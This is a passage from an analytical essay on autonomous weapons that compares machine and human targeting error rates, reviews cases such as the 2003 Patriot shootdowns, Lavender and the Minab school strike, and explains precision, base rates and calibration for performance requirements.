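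Simpson and Müller answer that these civilians were already in danger, because the alternative to the machine is a war fought by people, who also kill civilians by mistake. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are better off with it if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions, of which the stricter applies. The risk to civilians must be lower than with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible.

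The second condition does not depend on human performance, and it becomes more demanding as technology improves. An unchanged weapon could therefore meet it one year and fail it a few years later.

A fixed standard could allow some errors, such as one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants. Its advantage is that an army with careless soldiers would not get an easier test. But it could exclude a machine that made half as many errors as the soldiers it would replace, if that was still twice as many as the standard allowed. No drone, autonomous or remotely piloted, could meet a standard of perfection.

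### Certification instead of control

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want every weapon to remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed meaning. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One campaign group's definition requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Cook objects that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. He would instead weigh how long a weapon acts beyond human control, how large an area it covers and how well it discriminates between targets, so that strength on one count could make up for weakness on another.

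Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace human control with "meaningful human certification". She argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that a person under time pressure, with too much information and some of it wrong, already has little meaningful control. She sorts engagements by how uncertain the target is.

Uncertainty is low when the target is a fixed, well-mapped building or bridge. A Tomahawk cruise missile already hits such targets more reliably than a pilot, and mostly goes wrong when people choose the wrong target or enter the wrong data, as they did before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Uncertainty is high when a target is moving or appears unexpectedly, as when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Here Cummings wants proof that the machine is significantly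 better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to sudden changes and following the rules of engagement. In 2019 she judged that systems relying on machine vision could not meet this standard.

Cummings proposes two layers of certification. For each mission, a senior decision-maker and their staff would certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The weapon's design would need separate certification that it can find and engage such targets with better odds than a human and resist hacking. Manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them would carry the burden of proof, under international standards that do not yet exist. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

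This puts the effort before launch, where it can do the most good. But the proposal does not say who would check the evidence, and both the manufacturer and its customer want the weapon to pass. Certification also does not remove the need for control, because a certificate is valid only for the conditions in which the weapon was tested. Somebody still has to keep the weapon within those conditions, and limits on time and area like Cook's are one way to do that.

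### Which person is the machine compared with?

"Better than a human" means little unless it's clear which human is meant. The table compares a hypothetical machine, which makes 20 false engagements in every 1,000 encounters with possible targets, with four invented human records.

| Comparator | False engagements per 1,000 encounters | Does the machine do at least as well? | Does it make half as many errors or fewer? |
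|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier under fire | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Average remote drone crew | 30 | Yes | No |
| Well-trained crew with time to check | 15 | No | No |
| Crew reviewing the machine's proposals | 10 | No | No |

The same machine is a clear improvement, an adequate substitute or a danger to civilians, depending on the row.

Arkin's case is strongest when the machine is compared with a soldier under fire. A remote crew is also out of danger and can use the same sensors, so two of the machine's main advantages largely disappear. Violations by soldiers can be reported using a camera, without arming the machine. Its remaining advantages are speed, freedom from emotion and perhaps resistance to false assumptions. Freedom from emotion matters less if the machine is compared with the "competent and conscientious human soldier" whom some critics of these weapons have in mind, because such a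 soldier does not shoot civilians in revenge.

Crews working with machines are the hardest standard for an autonomous machine to beat, because software good enough to choose targets could also advise a person. In the example, the crew rejects 10 of the 20 false engagements the machine proposes. If the crew approved every proposal, all 20 would remain and its review would only add delay. Crews also reject some lawful targets, which adds missed engagements. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring how people behave when reviewing a machine's proposals.

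When jamming cuts the link to the crew, the alternative to an autonomous attack might be artillery, a less accurate drone or no attack at all. Even a mediocre machine might kill fewer civilians than artillery would. Not attacking causes no false engagements, so if that is the alternative, what the attack achieves has to justify the machine's errors.

The machine is best compared with the safest option the commander actually has, because the law requires choosing the means of attack that minimise civilian harm. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this duty would oblige a state to use autonomous weapons if they harmed fewer civilians than soldiers would. By the same reasoning, the state would have to keep a person in the loop wherever that harmed fewer civilians than the weapons would alone.

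### Refusal at any score

Some objections to autonomous weapons are predictions about performance. According to Cook, Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that software could not judge a person's intentions or weigh military advantage against civilian harm. Good enough test results could in principle answer this objection. Other objections would remain even if the weapon were more accurate than any person.

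One argument for barring the machine whatever its score is that killing requires moral judgement. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings quoted by Heller, held that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use force. In his view, a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in 2018 that the attacker's intention must be directly linked to the result. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know which vehicle it will attack, where or when, so arguably never forms an intention about that attack. The ICRC added in 2021 that people can show restraint and spare someone they could lawfully kill.

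The dignity objection is that the weapon kills a person because a sensor reading matches a profile, and nobody considers them as a human being first. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, says that weapons which target people reduce them to data points. Campaigners call this digital dehumanisation.

Few of these organisations want to ban everything that meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people. It objected to targeting people on grounds of algorithmic bias as well as dignity. A weapon that attacks only radars or missiles could remain legal if people kept enough control over it.

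### Do the critics idealise human judgement?

Heller replies that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger and fear in check. As evidence he cites a 1993 study in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They ignored base rates, gave too little thought to how reliable their sources were, and favoured evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. People who supervise a machine also question it less the more reliable it is.

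Heller also thinks that the moral objections would apply equally to weapons already in use. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not consider its victims as individuals, and neither do gunners firing at an area. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range, so its users do not intend to sink a particular one. Compassion cannot prevent accidental killings, and it rarely affects killing at a distance. In any case, he says, the people who set the machine's targeting rules have decided to kill, and the machine itself decides nothing.

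The critics reply that the legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would do, and is not lowered by evidence that real attackers often do worse. They add that bias can also affect the people who write the targeting rules. Heller expects those people to do better because they have time to think, which is why he prefers certification to control. He is probably right on average, but the planners who chose the coordinates of the Chinese embassy made their mistake outside the heat of battle.

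The comparison with bombers and artillery can also count against those older weapons. If dignity forbids killing people as data points, some older practices may be wrong too. A long history of use does not show that a practice is acceptable, since most governments agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after decades of laying them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), concedes that the strongest version of the argument from respect works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool of the person who sends it, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. He still thinks disrespect of this conventional kind is enough to justify a ban. Simpson and Müller start from a similar premise but expect the convention to change as people get used to robots, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But a treaty can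 shape conventions too, so the fact that respect is conventional does not settle which convention governments should adopt.

Heller admits that there is no way to rebut someone who would forbid these weapons even if they killed fewer civilians, because one either accepts that premise or rejects it. His reply about who decides is convincing for a torpedo hunting submarines. It is weaker for a drone that, hours after launch, attacks a man because of how he is behaving, since whoever set the rules knew nothing about him. The case for forbidding these weapons is therefore strongest when they target people.

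### Can fewer errors justify different errors?

A policy can lower the average risk of death while raising it for some people. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces the deaths to 20. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which reduces the deaths to 11. Simpson and Müller consider the second policy objectionable because it makes a minority five times as likely to die as before. They argue that those who impose a risk should try to protect each person exposed to it.

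They think autonomous weapons are more like a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths. The attacker's soldiers correspond to the first half and the enemy's civilians to the second. The reduction in risk is unequal, but everyone is safer than before.

Whether real weapons fit that description depends on how their errors are distributed across groups. Suppose human crews in a district mistakenly kill ten civilians, one of them a farmer. A machine kills only seven, but five are farmers, because its software mistakes their long tools for rifles. Total deaths fall by 30 percent, while the danger to farmers rises fivefold. Simpson and Müller reject this kind of trade-off, and a test that reported only the average would miss it. Because soldiers have prejudices too, a test should compare the machine's errors with human errors for each group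 separately.

Machines also make mistakes that no person would. Cummings gave the example of image software that failed to recognize ordinary vehicles, such as a school bus, in unusual positions of the kind common on a battlefield. It makes no difference to the victim whether a person might have made the same mistake, so if a machine made ten bizarre errors in place of a hundred ordinary ones, the fact that they were bizarre would not alone be a good reason to reject it.

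But strange errors have practical consequences. A commander who cannot foresee them cannot take precautions against them, and an enemy who discovers one can provoke it deliberately. Aircraft running the same software may also all make the same mistake on the same morning, before anyone has noticed the first one, whereas tired crews will make different mistakes on different days. The aircraft could therefore do much more harm in a single day than human crews with the same average error rate.

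## How often do people and present machines attack the wrong target?

Showing that a machine attacks the wrong target less often than people do requires error rates for both, measured on the same task under the same conditions. No armed force appears to have published the error rate for people (the human baseline) in attacks from the air. The available evidence consists of investigated mistakes, some counts of strikes and deaths, and test scores for object-recognition software.

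### How people mistake civilians and friends for enemies

CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that in about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan, soldiers or aircrew aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters. In roughly the other half, the civilians were near a lawful target. Because these figures are shares of casualties, they do not show how often American forces were wrong when they decided to fire.

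In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for insurgents. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers' observation post every day for a week. The soldiers saw four people moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung across the back. They assumed the four were men because none wore a headscarf, but the girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The American attack killed one girl and wounded four.

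Fear and haste can explain some attacks on the wrong target, but crews who were safe and had time have made similar mistakes. In Uruzgan in February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video told the crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, who believed an attack was coming even though the vehicles had moved about 12 kilometres away. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

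On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American analysts followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber and his water containers for explosives. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and found no breach of the law. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended giving someone the job of challenging the team's assumptions.

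Trained pilots have also misidentified their own side's aircraft at close range. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for that area, and a second electronic check gave no steady reply. The lead pilot flew past and identified them as Soviet-built Hinds. His wingman was unsure, but radioed an answer that the leader took as agreement. The crew of a radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters.

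The Kabul and Uruzgan cases are evidence that distance from danger is not enough to make people careful. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and a failure to share information between units. It also thinks the drones' reputation for precision led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. CNA limits the finding to that time and place, and crews flying different missions would face different risks.

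### Accurate weapons and outdated records

On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The weapons worked, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. It had been looking for a Yugoslav arms procurement office and had estimated the office's position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, which led it to the embassy instead. Military planners then checked the coordinates against databases that still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. That July, the agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress it was the only target the agency had nominated in the campaign.

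Twenty-seven years later, on 28 February 2026, a much deadlier mistaken strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It was the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The likely cause was outdated targeting data, according to Ali and Stewart's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (2026).

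People had chances to catch the error. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

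How much software contributed to the strike on the Iranian school is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources in March who said that people had made the mistake. Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, had recommended the site. A partisan newsletter summarised Bloomberg's findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which goes further than the findings themselves. They list overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts.

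These accounts are compatible, because software can propose a site based on a bad record that people then fail to check. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October.

An autonomous weapon that relied on the same records would have attacked the same buildings. It could do better only by comparing the records with current information and holding fire when they disagreed. US Central Command has moved partly in that direction. Since Minab, it has tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

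### Counts of strikes and deaths

Investigated cases show how mistakes happen but not how often, because cases are often chosen for investigation after journalists have found the victims. Calculating a rate requires a total, such as the number of attacks in a campaign. The closest figures come from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, which estimated in 2021 that the United States had carried out more than 91,000 airstrikes in 20 years and killed up to 48,308 civilians. The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites these figures along with a study that found most incidents had not been investigated.

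Airwars' counts for individual campaigns are more useful. Its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) uses Airwars' records for Somalia, where in December 2017 American forces began using Project Maven software to find targets in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the Somali figures.

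| Campaign | US strikes | Recorded civilian harm | Minimum civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, two years before Maven | 64 | About 1 strike in 7 | 25 |
| Somalia, two years after | 153 | More than 1 strike in 5 | 79 |
| Yemen, seven weeks in 2025 | More than 1,000 | At least 30 incidents | 224 |

For Yemen, this comes to about three harmful incidents per hundred strikes. In its own report, the Pentagon acknowledges only three incidents, with 5, 80 and 68 deaths, which would make the rate about a tenth as high. Neither rate measures misidentification. The 80 people, most of them port staff, died in strikes on the port of Ras Isa, which the United States had meant to hit. Whether the port was a lawful target and whether the deaths were proportionate are separate questions from whether it was misidentified.

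The Somali figures do not show that Maven made attacks less accurate. Recorded deaths tripled largely because there were more than twice as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before the software arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the requirement of near certainty in part of the country, and it also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could explain the increase. Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound.

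A better comparison would separate strikes that used AI from those that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not keep a record, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented mistakes by a weapon with an automatic mode come from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. By contrast, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew believed the aircraft was diving, although the ship's computer had correctly shown it climbing.

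The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile designed to home on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communications that might have corrected the mistake. The Patriot's crew believed they were under attack and fired. According to the British inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the crew had been trained on general threats but not to recognise false alarms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, says the operator had less than ten seconds to act.

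The Army then ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. Ten days later the new safeguard failed. CNA and ARI describe the sequence:

1. A radar aircraft reported two returning F/A-18s as friendly. The Patriot system tracked them too, but listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the friendly report.
2. The software classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile that would land in the area the battery was defending.
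3. The officer in charge, who had not examined the track or followed the earlier reports, ordered the launchers to be made ready.
4. Because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to start the attack. It fired within seconds.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist quoted by ARI, concluded that the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The officer had taken the step that was supposed to exercise human control, but thought of it as preparation. CNA adds that planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and that the battery had not consulted a higher headquarters that had more complete information. CNA describes these Patriot functions as automated rather than autonomous because they followed fixed rules.

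In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure and crews who had learned to trust its software, and recommended more human oversight. The board also provided the figures needed to calculate an error rate, which is rare in this field. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the eleven engagements were false. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

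Patriot almost never misclassified a friendly aircraft, yet nearly one in five of its engagements was against its own side. Few Iraqi missiles but a great many friendly aircraft were in the air, so even a tiny error rate per aircraft produced a large share of false engagements.

### How well software recognises targets

The most direct comparison of people and targeting software dates from 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure dropped below 30 percent. Press accounts give little detail about how the test was designed. A single accuracy figure also does not separate objects the software missed from objects it mislabelled, and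 only mislabelling is likely to get a civilian killed.

These results are dated, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then and Maven has changed with it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with analysts. Maven's earliest versions did far worse, with detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30 percent and sometimes below 10, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Bot Mutiny cites.

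Unfamiliar surroundings are a persistent problem for this software because it learns from examples. ARI reports that Maven had been trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The developers had to collect satellite images of Ukraine and retrain it.

Overconfidence is a more serious failure for a weapon, because a decision threshold protects people only if the software's confidence matches how often it is right. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force program that had been trained to find a single missile seen at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 percent. A drone using this software with a decision threshold of 85 percent would have fired, and been wrong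 about three times in four.

Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because of camouflage. The targets it misses would be missed engagements, which lose the attacker an opportunity but do not in themselves endanger civilians. An army that made the software less strict to find more targets would probably also get more false engagements.

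A correct detection may still lead to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the attack hit labourers after a correct detection, which showed that there was a vehicle but not who was inside.

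### Why a hit rate says nothing about the choice of target

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, reported that small attack drones in Ukraine hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with automatic guidance. With that guidance, one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from experience at the front, not a controlled trial. The Royal United Services Institute in London reported the same year that 20 to 40 percent of manually flown drones reached their targets.

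Most of the improvement comes from terminal guidance keeping drones on course after they lose their video link, which often happens when they descend behind trees or buildings or fly into jamming. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the hit rate measures only how reliably the drone reaches it.

Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and mistakenly aim five of them at civilian vehicles. With a hit rate of 15 percent, the drones will hit about 14 lawful targets and, on average, fewer than one civilian vehicle. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, they will hit about 71 lawful targets and nearly four civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles make up 5 percent of the hits in both cases, but with guidance each mistake in choosing a target is five times as likely to kill someone.

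Guidance could reduce harm overall, because an army might need fewer launches and fewer drones would crash in the wrong place. But a guided drone's 75 percent success rate is no evidence that the same software could be trusted to pick the target.

### Lavender and the 90 percent sample

The Israeli army reportedly chose an acceptable error rate and acted on it during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described in +972 Magazine a database called Lavender. It scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers used the scores as advice and approved the attacks, which aircrews carried out.

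About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then authorised wide use of the list. At its peak it contained some 37,000 names, so if the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Abraham's sources mentioned police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

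A decision threshold of 90 percent implies that killing the wrong person is nine times as bad as missing a militant. But the army's 90 percent was an average for the whole list, which is a weaker standard than 90 percent certainty for each attack. If the army was 99 percent certain about half the names and 81 percent certain about the rest, the average would be 90 percent, but a 90 percent threshold for each attack would rule out the second half. An army that checks only the average cannot know how many of its targets fall below the threshold.

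The sample also measured only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether he was the man in the house when the bomb fell or who else was there. Officers told Abraham that the army often attacked such men at home and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Nobody has published the sample behind the 90 percent accuracy figure, so outsiders cannot check it. The error rate in actual attacks could have been much lower than 10 percent if analysts examined each target independently, but would have been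 about 10 percent if they only spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

### Which figures can be compared

These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Lavender was wrong about one in ten of the names it listed, but listing a name is not an attack. Patriot was wrong in nearly one in five engagements. The Afghan figure is the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification, which was half. That share also depends on how many bystanders are killed, so an army that halved both its false engagements and its bystander deaths could still report 50 percent.

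Two comparisons are reasonable, though neither covers the whole decision to attack. Maven and the analysts did the same kind of work, and in 2024 the analysts did it better. Ukrainian drones with and without guidance attack similar targets in the same war, and those with guidance are much more likely to reach them.

The human baseline also changes over time. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan planned operations around the risk to civilians and studied normal daily life before judging behaviour suspicious. Civilian casualties from its operations fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to missions or to the force's own safety. A machine that outperformed crews in 2008 might therefore have done worse than crews in 2011.

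To measure the baseline properly, an armed force would have to record every attack it considered, including those it decided against, establish what each target really was, and note whether software had proposed it. Attackers seldom learn the truth about people they decided not to shoot, so failures to attack valid targets would be the hardest errors to count. CNA recommended in 2018 that governments compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

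## How can the standard be written as a measurable requirement?

A government can state how well a machine must perform even without a published human baseline. To write this as a performance requirement, it has to specify which mistakes to count, what to divide the count by, and under what conditions to measure.

Hall (2017) explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that American military requirements usually contain two values: a "threshold", which is the worst performance the armed forces will accept, and an "objective", which is the performance they would like. (This threshold describes the whole system, unlike the decision threshold for a single attack.) In one of Hall's examples, a system must pass on data about a target within 10 seconds, and preferably within 5. Hall, an analyst for the Joint Staff, also lists three requirements that he thinks should be mandatory for the safety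 of autonomous weapons. They cover the protection of friendly personnel, the system's own survival and its connection to military networks, but not how many times it attacks the wrong target.

### Counting the mistakes

In a test where the examiners know what every object is and the commander wants every lawful target attacked, each object falls into one of four categories.

| | Lawful target | Not a lawful target |
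|---|---|---|
| System attacks | Correct engagement | False engagement |
| System holds fire | Missed engagement | Correctly left alone |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- The *false engagement rate* is the share of objects that are not lawful targets that the system attacks anyway.
- The *missed engagement rate* is the share of lawful targets that it fails to attack.
- *Recall* is the share of lawful targets that it does attack, so recall and the missed engagement rate add up to 100 percent.
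- *Precision* is the share of the system's selections that really are lawful targets.

Suppose an aircraft observes 10,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets, a base rate of 2 percent. The system correctly selects 190 of the lawful targets (95 percent) and wrongly selects 98 of the other 9,800 objects (1 percent). Of its 288 selections, 190 are correct, a precision of 66 percent. If it fired at everything it selected, about one attack in three would be unlawful.

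A manufacturer could describe the same system as 98.9 percent accurate, because it classified 9,892 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a system that never fired would be 98 percent accurate on the same objects.

To reach 95 percent precision with 190 correct selections, the system could make only 10 wrong ones, or about 1 per 1,000 non-targets. That is a tenth of its present rate. Engineers can usually lower the rate by making the software stricter, but it then finds fewer targets. If the stricter version found only 120 of the 200 targets, it could make just six wrong selections to meet the same requirement, or about 1 per 1,600 non-targets.

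### Why the same system passes at sea and fails in a town

Precision also depends on the place. With a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false engagement rate *f*,

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to the same system, with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false engagement rate, in three invented settings.

| Setting | Lawful targets per 10,000 objects | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Precision | False engagement rate needed for 95% precision |
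|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20 | 19 | 100 | 16% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Roads behind the front | 200 | 190 | 98 | 66% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sea area with little civilian traffic | 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 96% | 1 in 80 |

This system reaches 95 percent precision only where at least one object in six is a lawful target. The comparison probably overstates the system's performance in the town, because buildings and crowds are likely to make the software worse at recognising objects.

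Yet the fishing boats in the sea area are no safer than the cars in the town. The system wrongly selects 1 percent of each, which at sea means 80 boats. Precision is high there only because there are so many warships to attack. A requirement therefore needs both a minimum precision and a limit on the false engagement rate. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had the opposite problem, with a tiny false engagement rate but poor precision.

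The base rate can also change during an operation. Suppose the aircraft destroys all 190 targets it found on the roads. The next day another 9,800 civilian vehicles pass, but only 10 lawful targets remain. With the same software, the system still finds 95 percent of them, but its precision drops to about 9 percent.

### From a confidence score to a decision to fire

Image-recognition software typically gives each object a label and a score between 0 and 1. The simplest firing rule is to attack when the label is on the approved list and the score exceeds a cut-off. More careful rules require repeated observations. In *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a simulated drone had to detect an object with enough confidence, see it from several viewpoints and give it the same label in consecutive frames before it could engage.

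Classifying the same object in several frames adds less evidence than it seems to. If the software mistakes a bus seen from above for a missile launcher, it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. A rule that treats ten such frames as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the probability that the classification is correct.

The cut-off should follow from the decision threshold, which depends on how bad a false engagement is compared with a missed one. The threshold is a probability, but the software's score can be treated as one only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. About 95 of every 100 objects with a calibrated score of 0.95 are lawful targets. The experimental Air Force program that greatly overstated the certainty of its missile identifications was badly uncalibrated.

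Engineers can check calibration by grouping test objects by score and counting how many in each group the software labelled correctly. If only 70 percent of the objects scored around 0.95 are lawful targets, engineers can adjust the software to report 0.70 instead. The correction is reliable only in conditions like those of the test, and a different base rate (the share of objects that are lawful targets) is enough on its own to make it inaccurate.

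Suppose half the objects in the test are lawful targets, and 95 percent of the objects that score 0.95 are lawful targets. A lawful target is then 19 times as likely as another object to receive that score. In an area where only 2 percent of objects are lawful targets, other objects outnumber them 49 to 1, so for every 19 lawful targets that score 0.95, 49 other objects will too. The probability that an object with that score is a lawful target is therefore 19/68, or 28 percent. An object in that area would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 95 percent probability of being a lawful target.

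If engineers know the new base rate, they can correct for it. In a war they have only an estimate, and intelligence that overstates the number of enemy vehicles will make the drone fire on too little evidence.

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. Software that gave every object in this area a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but would never find a target. A minimum precision can't replace the cut-off for individual attacks either, because precision is only an average, like the 90 percent reported for the Lavender list.

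### Numbers that already govern weapons

Governments have set numerical limits for weapons before, though none of the main examples measures the choice of target.

| Standard | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, for scattered anti-personnel mines | At most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days | Mines that remain dangerous for too long |
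| US cluster munitions policy of 2008 | At most 1% | Bomblets that fail to explode |
| US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 | Fuzes that arm or fire before anyone starts the arming sequence |
| US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E | Bands, the lowest being under 1 in 1,000,000 | Accidents over the life of an item, graded by severity |

The mine limits come from a protocol to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The protocol bans anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery unless they meet both limits. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines that miss either limit are allowed only inside a marked, monitored area that keeps civilians out. Together, the limits mean that if 10 percent of mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up that deactivates them must not fail in more than about 1 percent of those cases.

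Mines are the closest precedent because no person chooses their victims. The limits on mines cover how long they stay dangerous, but not whom they kill during that time. A mine due to destroy itself on its thirtieth day complies even if it kills a child on its second.

The American limit on cluster munitions has a similar gap, because a bomblet that explodes in a crowd counts as a success. Its history also shows that a government can remove a limit it set for itself when the limit becomes inconvenient. The Pentagon announced in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) that 99 percent of bomblets would have to explode on contact by 2018. The rule allowed no waivers, according to FAS's *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. In November 2017, shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon dropped the rule. The new policy let commanders use less reliable munitions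 in extreme situations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) notes that the policy set no new deadline for replacing them.

Fuze designers can reach a failure rate of one in a million by combining independent safety features. One lock might open only under the acceleration of launch, and another only after a different physical event. If each fails once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in a million times. Two recognition programs trained on similar pictures don't offer this protection, because they are likely to be wrong about the same objects.

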